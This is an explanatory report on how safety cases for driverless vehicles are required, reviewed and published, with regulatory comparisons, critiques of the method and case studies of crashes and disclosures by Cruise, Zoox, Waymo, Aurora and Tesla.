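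The depth of review depends partly on which tests assessors choose. Proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would let them base tests on the claims in the safety case, and test the vehicle inside, at the edge of or outside its operational design domain. For example, if a safety case claimed that a car detects pedestrians 14 metres away, an assessor could test it with a dummy placed behind a van. Tests could also be virtual if the simulation is suitable. Another proposal would require the manufacturer to find the root cause of any collision during testing and, if its system contributed, show before approval that it had dealt with the cause.

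After launch, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles and report safety problems to the authorities. The drafting group has already listed the safety case requirements among the provisions to amend or improve. A separate list of subjects that the original rules did not address includes remote assistance, which California already requires applicants to describe in some detail. The group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

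Sidley's and NHTSA's summaries of the main provisions mention submitting a safety case to regulators but not publishing it. A country could add a publication requirement, because the 1998 agreement behind the global version lets governments set stricter rules.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, but the system it created is not yet complete. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) describes three parts of that system. Type approval covers the vehicle's technical standards, authorisation is meant to ensure that it can drive safely and legally without a driver, and regulation continues once it is in use. A vehicle could therefore meet the technical standards and still be refused authorisation because of how it drives.

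The Act divides responsibility between two bodies. The authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. On journeys that need nobody on board to take charge, an operator must keep the vehicle roadworthy and respond to breakdowns and other incidents, according to the Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*. Their safety arguments will have to fit together. If the developer assumes that someone will help a stranded car within two minutes, but the operator only has enough staff to get there in ten, each plan could be reasonable on its own and the service would still be unsafe.

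The government has not settled exactly what an applicant must submit. It is still preparing the secondary legislation (the detailed rules made under the Act) and plans to have it ready by the second half of 2027. The Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date for the full framework. Future Transport News' *UK launches consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles* (2026) reported that the government has launched a pilot programme for self-driving vehicles. Some services may therefore start before the permanent rules take effect.

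When deciding whether to authorise a vehicle, the transport secretary must have "particular regard" to a statement of safety principles, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles*. The draft statement has ten principles, and the aim is for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). This aim is close to the UN standard and leaves the same question of how to measure the safety of such a driver.

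The secretary must also use the principles to assess the performance of self-driving vehicles every year. These assessments would test the original safety argument against experience, but they do not by themselves require the company to revise it.

Public consultation on the draft principles ran from 17 June to 9 September 2026, and the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) said that respondents did not need technical expertise. People could therefore comment on the standard for every vehicle, but rules still to come will determine whether they can read the safety argument for a particular one.

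### Trials in Britain

A company can already test automated vehicles on any British road without a permit, as long as it follows the law. It needs insurance, a roadworthy vehicle and a driver or operator, inside or outside the vehicle, who is ready to take control. Under the code of practice for trials, the company should also write a safety case and publish an abridged version.

In the code's November 2023 text, the Department for Transport lists what the full safety case should cover, including the planned trial, evidence that it can proceed safely, the training of safety drivers, who is responsible for what, and how the company has consulted other road users. The list is not exhaustive, and it does not specifically mention acceptance criteria or test results.

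No national authority has to approve the safety case before a trial. The company should tell the government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles about the trial and send it any published safety case. Under the code, companies also need to show local authorities, landowners and insurers that they have a suitable safety case, according to TRL's *Trialling organisation guidance*. National Highways, which runs England's motorways and main A-roads, has its own guidance, *Safety risk assurance for connected and autonomous CAV trials*. Insurers or landowners who find the safety case unconvincing can refuse to cooperate, which may be a more effective check than the code itself, although they might care mainly about their own liability.

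The code defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and recommends updating the safety case regularly "where possible". The code is not law, but failing to follow it could count against a company in court.

The request for publication is also weak because the code doesn't specify when a company must publish or what the public version must keep. A company could publish halfway through the trial and argue that it had followed the code. The code suggests including useful information, contact details and reassurance for people the trial affects, but a company could provide all of these without listing any hazards.

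The Department for Transport revised its code, *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019), on 24 June 2026. The update note mentions safety drivers, terminology and contact details, but not safety cases, so the code probably still recommends publishing them.

Some organisations have followed it. TRL, for example, published *SMLL Abridged Safety Case for automated public road trials London* for trials with vehicles from the developer StreetDrone, and *StreetWise Abridged Safety Case for public road trials of Automated Vehicles* for another set of trials in the city. Both summarise the trials and how TRL manages their risks. TRL aims to make those risks "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle from the same tradition as Lord Robens's report. Both safety cases rely on trained safety drivers.

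This reliance limits what people can learn from a trial's safety case about a later driverless service. Suppose the software would hit someone once every 10,000 miles, but an alert safety driver prevents 99 out of 100 of these collisions. The trial would then have one collision every million miles. An organiser such as TRL could make an honest case for that trial, but if the company removed the driver and changed nothing else, collisions would be 100 times as frequent. The driverless service would need a new argument, but the code's request for a public version applies to the trial's safety case.

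Residents can also ask public authorities for documents under the Freedom of Information Act. Disclosure is the default, but an authority can withhold information for reasons such as harm to a company's commercial interests, usually after weighing the public interest. If a company gives its full safety case to a council, a resident could request it. The code warns companies to consider this when they share information, and a cautious company might show the council less.

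| | EU approval | UN rules | British authorisation | British trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the company submits | Two sets of documents; it keeps the confidential analysis for inspection | A safety case and evidence of safety management | Not settled | No compulsory national submission; it shows others that it has a suitable safety case |
| Who examines it | Approval authority or technical service | The same where type approval applies; otherwise national law decides | Transport secretary | Local authorities, landowners and insurers may |
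| Standard | No more risk than comparable manual driving, overall and by scenario | No unreasonable risk; a competent and careful driver | At least a careful and competent driver | No unreasonable risk |
| Updates | Safety management certificate renewed every three years; yearly reports | Monitoring and reports to authorities | Yearly performance assessment; other details not settled | Regular updates where possible |
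| What reaches the public | No general duty to publish the argument; some documents on request | No publication duty in the main provisions | Not settled | An abridged safety case, if the company follows the code |

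## How can a safety case be wrong?

A safety case can be wrong even if every test result in it is accurate. For *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues searched 20 years of literature for published safety arguments with recorded defeaters. They found so few that they ended up with six arguments, including some of their own about small drones. The drone examples below come from that paper, which sorts them differently, and the delivery robot example comes from Diemert and Weber.

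| What goes wrong | Example | What a reader needs to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing hazard | Nobody considers that a drone's battery could come loose in flight | The list of hazards |
| False assumption | The battery has enough charge for the flight, assuming its monitor is calibrated, which it isn't | The assumption in writing and a way to check it |
| Weak evidence | The tests used to set the maximum wind speed left out turbulent wind | The test conditions |
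| Faulty inference | Two one-minute flights used little power, so the battery will last for eight minutes | The argument and a summary of the evidence |
| Outdated document | A city paints the edges of some pavements red, and a delivery robot can no longer find them | The date of the safety case and knowledge of what has changed since |
| Search only for support | The team cites the standard tests that the drone passed and ignores its failures in real conditions | The records the team left out |

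A reader who has only the argument can look for missing hazards and faulty inferences, but usually needs the test reports to find weak evidence. The last error is the hardest for outsiders to detect, because the document contains only what the team chose to include. It also makes the other errors more likely, since a team that expects to find the drone safe has little reason to ask about turbulent wind.

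### The loss of a Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a British reconnaissance aircraft, RAF Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In *The Nimrod Review*, published by the government in 2009, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. The manufacturer had fitted the original duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979, and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. Together these changes put fuel near a source of ignition.

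BAE Systems, the manufacturer, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence wrote a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case listed the fire hazard that destroyed XV230 as Hazard H73. But BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", and H73 was among them. The project team later rated H73 "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave thought was plainly wrong. The safety case also failed to address the lack of a fire suppression system in the part of the aircraft that H73 concerned.

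Three organisations could have caught the error. According to Haddon-Cave's report, BAE Systems deliberately concealed from its customer how many hazards were still open when it handed over the work in 2004. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task and did not read BAE Systems' reports carefully. QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical handover meeting, and later signed off the work without reading any of the reports. Anyone who read the reports could have noticed that much of the analysis was unfinished, even without knowing anything about fuel systems.

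Haddon-Cave also blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This belief gave people a reason not to look for problems. It was also a faulty inference, because the permanent refuelling equipment had been fitted for only about half of that time, and the aircraft were getting older and flying more demanding missions. In November 2004, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

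In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) added that the people who flew and maintained the Nimrods had no part in writing the safety case, and that very few knew it existed. He criticised military safety cases in general for giving minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and for describing old aircraft as they were designed instead of in their current condition. Audits tended to check whether staff had followed the process more than whether the argument was sound. Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints at his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, years before XV230 was lost.

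Despite all this, Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted the armed forces to keep them. He proposed renaming them "risk cases", making them much shorter, and having the armed forces or their regulator write them with help from front-line crews. Driverless vehicle developers already write their own safety cases, which makes it less likely that nobody in the company has read them but doesn't make the assessment independent.

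### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks safety cases have a more fundamental problem than careless work. She started studying them while advising the American inquiry into the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when many people wanted the United States to adopt them. She argued against adopting them in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), and summarised her argument in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers.

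Leveson's first objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence for what one already believes and to discount the rest. A team that sets out to argue that a system is safe will tend to find reasons why it is. Leveson thinks reviewers have the same bias, so adding one may not help much. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further, saying researchers have shown that an untainted safety case is "extremely difficult, or even impossible" to produce.

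Leveson also doubts that regulators can judge the arguments. If each applicant can choose its own methods, the regulator has to understand all of them. A European regulator once told her that the systems in his industry had become too complex to understand in detail, so he relied on the applicants' probability calculations. She asked how he could tell whether the calculations were reasonable, and he had no answer. California's vehicle regulator could easily end up in the same position if it chose not to consult outside experts.

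Even a regulator with the right expertise needs enough staff. Leveson reported that Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as oil rigs and Norway had about 100 people checking 105 installations. The United States had roughly 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations. She preferred rules that prescribe specific measures, partly because they take fewer people to enforce. She also pointed out that civil aviation, which has one of the best accident records, relies on such rules.

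In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson agreed that confirmation bias was a real problem, but thought Leveson had paid too little attention to the remedy, a strong regulator that challenges each safety case. Wilkinson had worked on the safety case systems for offshore oil in both Britain and Australia, so he knew how they worked but also had a stake in them. He thought Leveson relied too heavily on the Nimrod example, and that her comparison with American nuclear submarines, which have an excellent record and no safety cases, was not very useful. One organisation runs a few classes of similar submarines, so it can write detailed rules for them, whereas oil platforms differ widely and belong to many companies.

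Driverless vehicles are somewhere in between. A company's robotaxis may be nearly identical, but each company has its own sensors and software, and nobody has the decades of experience that went into aviation's rules. Prescriptive rules for the driving software are therefore hard to write, though they could still work for some situations, such as railway crossings.

Ladkin (2014), replying on the same mailing list, asked why, if confirmation bias was such a serious problem, the engineers who approve aircraft designs for the American aviation regulator did not suffer badly from it too. The question is fair because someone who checks compliance with a rule can also see what they expect to see. But a rule at least limits what they have to judge. It is easier to check whether a car has two independent braking systems than whether a developer has thought of every important hazard.

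### Looking for reasons to doubt

Several researchers accept much of Leveson's diagnosis and want to change how people write safety cases. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) proposes that the writer check for problems after each step before continuing. In his insulin pump example, the writer divides the claim that the pump is adequately safe for routine use into claims about low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection, then asks what could be wrong with that division before trying to support any of the three.

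Hawkins also separates arguments about risk from arguments about confidence. "The pump stops if it detects an air bubble" would be part of the risk argument, and "the engineers who tested the bubble detector were qualified" would support confidence in that argument. If the two are mixed together, a long account of staff training can hide that nobody has explained what happens when the detector fails. The method seems sensible, but a worked example can't show that it reduces accidents.

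*Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends recording defeaters and how the team answered them as an essential part of the safety case. It also proposes a "countercase", which argues that the top-level claim is false. For a robotaxi, one group of engineers would use the same test data to write the best argument they could that the vehicle was not safe enough for its operational design domain. The group would then be rewarded for finding problems, although the engineers may hold back if they expect a good countercase to annoy their managers.

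External reviewers are another defence, but *Assurance 2.0* notes that they usually arrive near the end of the work. By then, the developer may have promised a launch date. A late review can still be useful. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outsiders spent about four person-months reviewing an AI developer's published safety case and found substantive new concerns.

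Other researchers have tried to calculate how confident a reader should be in a safety case. They assign a degree of confidence to each piece of evidence and combine these into a figure for the top-level claim. Rushby (2017) reports that Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, examined 12 such methods. They changed the inventors' own examples and found that every method could produce implausible results.

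A small difference in confidence in each claim can greatly change confidence in the whole safety case. As a simplified example, suppose a case has 500 claims, all of them must be true, and errors in them are independent. If a reader is 99.9 per cent confident in each claim, confidence in the whole is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. At 99.99 per cent per claim, it is about 95 per cent. Hardly anybody could say whether they are 99.9 or 99.99 per cent confident in a training record or a brake test, yet that difference decides whether the vehicle looks ready. The calculation also leaves out any hazard that nobody wrote a claim about.

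### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

Nobody has good evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins called the evidence for the method's value "poor" in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021), even though they work at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the modern method. The main study of effectiveness they found was based on a literature review and interviews in which practitioners reported their own experience. They described accounts of big projects that had used safety cases successfully as "little more than detailed anecdotes".

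Wilkinson's best evidence for safety cases was a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra of how people perceived Britain's offshore system. It found good support for the view that safety cases helped companies identify and control hazards, and some companies had never thought about their operations in such a structured way. Views on whether safety cases improved safety culture were mixed, though generally positive. A company's belief that it has become better at finding hazards is weaker evidence than a fall in accidents, especially if the company has spent a lot of money on the process.

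It is hard to tell from accident rates whether safety cases work. Leveson wrote in 2011 that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replied that she gave no source for this and that published North Sea data did not support it. Even if she was right, drilling for oil might simply be more dangerous than the work in the other industries. Leveson also warned on the mailing list that linking countries' accident rates to their style of regulation was "dicey at best", and the same caution should apply to comparisons between industries. Disasters are also rare, and an industry that introduces safety cases after one usually changes many other things too.

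Habli and colleagues think it is useful to compare a safety case with what else a company could do with the same money and effort. A developer that spends a million pounds on its safety case might have prevented more crashes by spending it on extra track tests. Researchers would need access to safety cases to study this, and Habli and colleagues list the lack of public examples as one obstacle.

The evidence on whether reviewers find flaws is slightly better. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, two of the researchers separately read three public safety cases and marked faulty reasoning. Two of the cases covered European air traffic, and the third covered a radioactive waste store in Switzerland.

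| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Different flaws after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Air traffic management across Europe | 10 | 8 | 14 |
| Radioactive waste store | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The two reviewers marked only four of the same flaws in the first safety case. In all four, the evidence did not support the claim. Most were instances of one repeated mistake, which reviewer A stopped marking after the first few times. Outside that category, reviewer A found ten flaws and reviewer B found three, with no overlap. A developer that hired only reviewer B would have missed most of the flaws that reviewer A found.

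The two reviewers did better on a larger gap in the second safety case. Its argument was that Europe's airspace was safe as a whole if each of the areas it was divided into was safe. Both reviewers noticed that this ignored what happens when an aircraft passes from one area's controllers to the next.

The study was small, and it can't show how many flaws both reviewers missed. To measure that, researchers would have to plant flaws in a safety case and count how many the reviewers found, but such experiments are rare, if there are any. The study also didn't test whether the systems were unsafe, and a bad argument can have a true conclusion. It does suggest that a safety case needs several reviewers with different backgrounds, and that one independent assessor's approval is weak evidence that the argument is sound.

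### Cruise: what to do after a crash

Developers have not published the full safety cases for the vehicles in the incidents below, so any account of which claim failed is inferred from what happened on the road.

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

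In one of the two mistakes Koopman identifies, the robotaxi accelerated towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk before the crash, although it was easy to predict that another car would hit her. This probably contradicted a claim in the safety case about how the system anticipates danger. An outside reader would have had trouble finding the flaw without test results for similar scenes, because a claim like "the vehicle slows down when it predicts a conflict" sounds reasonable.

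The second mistake was moving with a person under the car. Pulling over after a collision is often sensible because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash, but it's only safe if the car has confirmed that nobody is underneath or in the way. If Cruise's safety case claimed that pulling over reduced the risk after a crash, it relied on the assumption that the car would do this, stated or not. An outsider could have questioned that assumption from a short description of what the car does after hitting someone, without test data or software. California's 2026 rules now require developers to address this risk.

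The crash record contained little warning. Cruise had publicised its first million driverless miles earlier in 2023, but a million miles may not include even one pedestrian trapped under a car.

### Zoox: smoke at a fire

On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). Firefighters had not yet put out traffic cones. The robotaxi braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. Nobody was hurt. Zoox decided on a recall after its safety committee met on 7 July, and had installed new software on its vehicles by 15 July. It found no similar events.

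The recall report suggests that Zoox had already thought of the hazard. It says the update "enhances existing capability" to detect heavy smoke, and mentions existing measures to keep the vehicles away from active fires. If both were in the safety case, it had identified the hazard, but its evidence that the vehicle could deal with that hazard was too weak.

The two safeguards may also have been less independent than they looked. Suppose the software misses the smoke at one fire in 100, and the operations staff fail to route the vehicle around one fire in 100. If the failures are independent, both happen at one fire in 10,000. But a fire that has just started may have no cones around it, and staff may not have heard about it yet. If both safeguards fail at the same new fires, they could fail together at close to one fire in 100.

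An outsider with a list of the hazards and safeguards could have asked whether the safeguards would fail together, and UL 4600's fire scene would be a good prompt for that question. But the outsider would have needed the smoke test results to know that the software was not good enough. Zoox's account of its general method would not have helped much with that.

### Waymo: a blackout and the freeways

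In December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights in much of San Francisco, and many Waymo robotaxis stopped in the road. Waymo said its cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes sent remote staff requests to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The blackout caused a surge in these requests, and some cars waited too long for a response.

The claim that failed was probably about remote assistance, perhaps because its evidence came from ordinary days. In a hypothetical example, 800 cars each request help once every two hours, and each request takes half a minute to handle. That is enough work for three to four people, so a team of ten seems generous. In a blackout, the same cars might each request help every ten minutes. That would require 40 people, and the team's queue would keep growing until the power came back or the cars stopped sending requests.

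An outside reader could have foreseen this problem. Koopman and Widen warned in 2024 that a power cut could affect a whole fleet at once, though they were more worried about crashes than blocked streets. The reader would have needed to know only that cars sometimes ask for help at dark signals and how many staff were available to answer. A safety case that gave only the average response time would have hidden the weakness.

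Waymo's withdrawal from freeways in 2026 is harder to interpret. Evidence from the road may have contradicted a claim about freeway driving. The monitoring part of the safety case may also have worked, with Waymo restricting the operational design domain before anyone was hurt. To judge these explanations, an outsider would need to know which safety performance indicators Waymo was tracking, what limits it had set before launch, and whether the vehicles had exceeded them.

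If Waymo published the relevant figures, readers could easily question some freeway claims in advance. With the response time and brakes from the earlier pedestrian example, a car needs about 69 metres to stop from 65 mph, so readers could check whether the detection range was long enough. They could also ask what the car does when it can't continue, since stopping in the lane is far more dangerous on a freeway than on a quiet street. They would need test results to judge whether the software recognises a half-finished lane closure at that speed.

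## How much have vehicle developers published?

No developer appears to have published a complete safety case, with its evidence, before launching a driverless service. Aurora probably came closest. In March 2025, shortly before its trucks began hauling freight without human operators, it published a safety report of about 75 pages. It gave the completed safety case to government agencies but not to the public. Waymo and Zoox have published frameworks, and Tesla has published crash figures.

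A published safety case may exist even if a search doesn't find it. A small company could have posted one where few people would notice, or an agency could have released one in response to a records request. The comparison below also omits Kodiak, May Mobility, Motional, Cruise, Wayve and the Chinese operators, any of which may have published more than the companies it covers.

### Uber's list of goals

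Quartz reported that on 16 July 2019 Uber announced what it called the industry's first "safety case" and invited other developers to join in. The document was a framework for safety cases, not an argument that a particular car was safe. In 2018 one of Uber's test cars had killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel, and Uber had halted its self-driving programme for nine months. It published the framework before any driverless launch, but when it badly needed to regain the public's trust.

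Safety engineers disagreed about the value of Uber's Safety Case Framework. In a mailing list message titled *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"*, Thomas (2019) complained that Uber had published its goals without explaining how it would show it had met them. Thomas wanted to see one of the hardest goals, such as cybersecurity, worked through in enough detail to show why the evidence would be sufficient. Martin (2019) replied on the same list that Uber had at least challenged its rivals without a regulator forcing it to, whereas those rivals had written only "marketing material" for their voluntary submissions to NHTSA.

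Both had a point, because a structured set of goals is much easier to check for gaps than a brochure but doesn't show whether the developer has met any of them. Thomas's request would also have been fairly easy to grant, since working through one branch takes far less effort than publishing everything.

### Waymo

Waymo began by publishing a safety report (Waymo, 2017) on how it designed and tested its cars, which had driven 3.5 million miles on public roads. The company pointed out that 94 per cent of crashes involve human error. This is a reason to want a computer driver, but it doesn't show that a particular one is safe, because software can make mistakes that people wouldn't.

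In 2020 Waymo released its Safety Framework, which covers the company's principles, methods and governance. Waymo says it released the framework before launching its fully autonomous service in the Phoenix area, but gives only the year, so the public may have had anywhere from days to months to read it before the launch.

Waymo announced its approach to safety cases in March 2023 (Waymo, 2023). It argued that a developer must show that its vehicle meets the acceptance criteria, justify those criteria, and show that its evaluation methods are credible. To check Waymo against this standard, an outsider would have needed the criteria, which Waymo didn't set out in full until June 2025, and the thresholds, which it doesn't appear to have published. Waymo did publish the details of one method, collision avoidance testing, which is closer to what Thomas had asked of Uber.

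The twelve criteria from 2025 are the most informative part of Waymo's framework. Waymo called them the first disclosure by any autonomous vehicle company at that level of detail, and also described who makes the decision. But it doesn't give the figures for its "pre-specified targets", so a reader can't tell how far below the human crash rate a release has to be, or how close the last release came to failing.

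The 2023 and 2025 documents came out after Waymo had carried its first passengers in Phoenix, but people in cities that Waymo entered later could read them before service began there. The documents describe a general method and don't include results for those cities' streets.

Waymo has to file some other safety documents. For example, Waymo (2024) sent an updated passenger safety plan to the California Public Utilities Commission, which authorises its passenger service. The plan is public but isn't a safety case.

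### Waymo's crash data

Waymo has published far more about what happened after launch. Its Safety Impact website covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, including 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area and 67.1 million in Los Angeles. The rates below are crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
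|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag opens in the Waymo vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

Waymo's crash data come from reports that federal rules already require. Waymo adds its mileage in each city, which is needed to calculate a crash rate, and a benchmark based on police records from the same areas. It adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Researchers can download the federal report numbers and check how Waymo classified each crash.

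Waymo raises the human injury rate in this comparison because NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32 per cent of crashes with injuries. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82, which is still large. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse than they are on those measures.

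Some of the detail is more useful than the headline figures. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark. The reduction was smaller for rear-end injury crashes, with 88 compared with a predicted 169. In many of these, a human driver may have run into the robotaxi, but an outsider could reasonably ask whether the robotaxis brake unexpectedly. The reduction in injury crashes also varies by city, from 90 per cent in San Francisco to 65 per cent in Los Angeles.

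The figures for newer cities are much weaker evidence. Waymo reports a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where it had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers, at a rate of 0.22 serious crashes per million miles, would average about 1.9 over that distance and have a 15 per cent chance of having none. Waymo's record there could therefore be partly luck, although its record elsewhere makes this less likely.

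Readers also can't learn much about deaths from the data. A fleet would need to drive 273 million miles without a death to rule out a death rate above the national average, and Waymo has driven almost exactly that far. However, its main comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, so readers can't use it to check whether Waymo meets that standard, and Waymo changed its software many times over those miles. The human benchmarks leave out freeways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) noted that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

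Waymo describes its crash data as "retrospective validation" and says it uses the methods in its safety case to decide whether a vehicle is ready. It publishes the data about three months after each quarter ends, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). The crash record is good evidence that Waymo's past decisions worked out well, but it can't show whether the company has good reasons for its next decision.

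### Aurora

Aurora (2021) published the top four levels of its safety case framework on 17 August 2021, years before its driverless launch. It called itself the only company "currently operating" in the industry to have shared one. That wording excluded Uber, which had published its framework two years earlier but had since sold its self-driving unit to Aurora.

Aurora was still developing the evidence, and some of the claims are very general, such as "safety performance indicators are measured, analyzed, and used to monitor safety". Almost any developer could say this, and a reader would need to know the indicators and their limits to tell whether it meant anything.

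In January 2025 Aurora published *Aurora Informational Report*, a short report on its preparations for driverless trucks. In it, Beuse (2025) wrote that a few claims in the safety case were still open. Two months later, before the launch, Aurora released its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) so that people could see its work.

This report is much more specific than the framework. It gives the launch route, between Dallas and Houston, and a cruising speed of 65 mph. The trucks would drive day and night, in sustained winds of up to 25 mph and gusts of up to 35 mph, but not on icy roads. Remote staff could advise a truck but not drive it. If something failed, the truck would try to leave the highway and stop at a location Aurora had chosen in advance, because stopping on the shoulder of a busy road is dangerous.

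An outsider could use details like these to look for hazards. For instance, Aurora explains that a truck detects a collision, alerts a remote assistant and immobilises itself once it has stopped. A reader who knows about the Cruise crash would naturally ask how far the truck might travel between the impact and the stop, and whether it checks for a person underneath.

The report is less clear about rain. Aurora lists "light to medium rain" among the conditions it expected to handle at launch and as its technology progressed during 2025. Elsewhere it says it planned to add driverless operation in inclement weather during 2025. Someone living near the route might not have known whether a driverless truck would run in light rain on the first day.

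Aurora reports that its system would have prevented all 29 fatal crashes that its engineers recreated in simulation. These were the fatal crashes involving heavy trucks on the Dallas–Houston route between 2018 and 2022 in which the system could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash.

Even if the simulations were accurate and the 29 crashes were a random sample of such crashes, a system that failed to prevent one in ten of them would still have about a 5 per cent chance of preventing all 29. The test also covers only crashes that human drivers caused. A computer should avoid many of those simply because it doesn't fall asleep, but it might cause crashes that no human driver would, and old crash records can't be used to estimate how often.

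The report doesn't give a numerical threshold for launch. Aurora writes only that it "will have established an acceptable level of performance" by then. The report lists the kinds of data behind Aurora's safety performance indicators, such as hard braking and reaction times, but not the limits set for them. Aurora stages encounters with people lying on the road at test tracks because these are rare on highways, but the report doesn't include how often the trucks detected them. If tests show that a requirement isn't met, the Safety Review Board can accept the risk, but the report doesn't identify which risks the board accepted.

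Aurora presents the document as the fourth edition of its voluntary self-assessment for NHTSA, so it belongs with the safety reports. It is close to an abridged safety case, because it describes one planned operation and follows the five principles of the framework. But it doesn't set out the claims for the Dallas–Houston trucks or match each claim to its evidence. Aurora was still "on the verge" of closing the safety case when it published the report, so the public couldn't see how Aurora settled the last claims.

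Aurora finished the safety case before removing the operators. It shared the safety case with NHTSA, with the federal agency that regulates trucking companies, and with several Texas agencies, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Debuts First Driverless Trucking Service in US*. Aurora wrote in its launch announcement that safety cases promote transparency and build trust "with regulators and the public", but it gave the public the report instead of the safety case. It isn't clear how much of the evidence the agencies saw or whether they checked it. Still, a developer evidently can have a safety case ready to share before launch, so any decision to withhold it from the public must have a reason other than timing.

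### Zoox

Zoox published its framework in August 2026, the week it began charging passengers in Las Vegas. It had received a federal demonstration permit a year earlier, according to IAA Mobility (2026), and was carrying riders in San Francisco by November 2025. ConsumerAffairs' *Zoox opens San Francisco robotaxi service* then described a "go-slow approach to public disclosure". The framework was roughly on time if launch means the first paid ride, but by then free rides had exposed passengers and pedestrians to the vehicles for at least nine months.

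The framework contains enough engineering detail for an expert to question it. Zoox names its methods of hazard analysis and the federal datasets behind its human benchmark. It also describes a separate collision checker, which uses its own perception software to determine whether the planned path is safe. An expert could ask whether the checker and the main system might miss the same object, as both of Zoox's safeguards against fires may have done.

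But Zoox gives neither its target nor its current result, as The Next Web pointed out. If the benchmark were 1.1 injuries per million miles, the invented figure used earlier, "significantly safer" could mean 0.9 or 0.2. An outsider could rebuild part of the benchmark from the federal data, but would need to know how Zoox's mileage is split between slow and fast roads, and would still have no Zoox figure to compare it with.

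Zoox started with a small fleet and regularly compared the robotaxis' performance with its predictions, according to Axios. If it had also published a prediction before launch and the result a year later, readers could judge how well its forecasting method works. As Axios noted, the framework reflects Zoox's own assumptions, but it gives outside experts something concrete to examine.

### Tesla

Tesla doesn't appear to have published a safety case or a framework for its robotaxis. It has published outcome data, but withheld important parts for the first year.

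Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars. It started removing the monitors from some cars in January 2026, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026). Tesla had to report crashes to NHTSA but withheld the descriptions as "confidential business information", according to Fortune (2026). EVXL wrote that no other operator completely redacted its crash descriptions, and that Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nuro published detailed accounts.

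EVXL estimated that the robotaxis crashed about four times as often as average Tesla drivers, using Tesla's figure for those drivers. Without the descriptions, readers couldn't tell how many of the crashes were the robotaxi's fault, because reversing into a pole and being hit at a red light each count as one crash.

In May 2026 Tesla refiled its old incident reports without the confidentiality label. According to Electrek, they covered 17 incidents between July 2025 and March 2026, all with a safety monitor present. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported that at least two happened while a remote worker was driving the car. This detail is useful because remote driving has its own hazards, but Tesla had carried passengers for almost a year before the public could see it.

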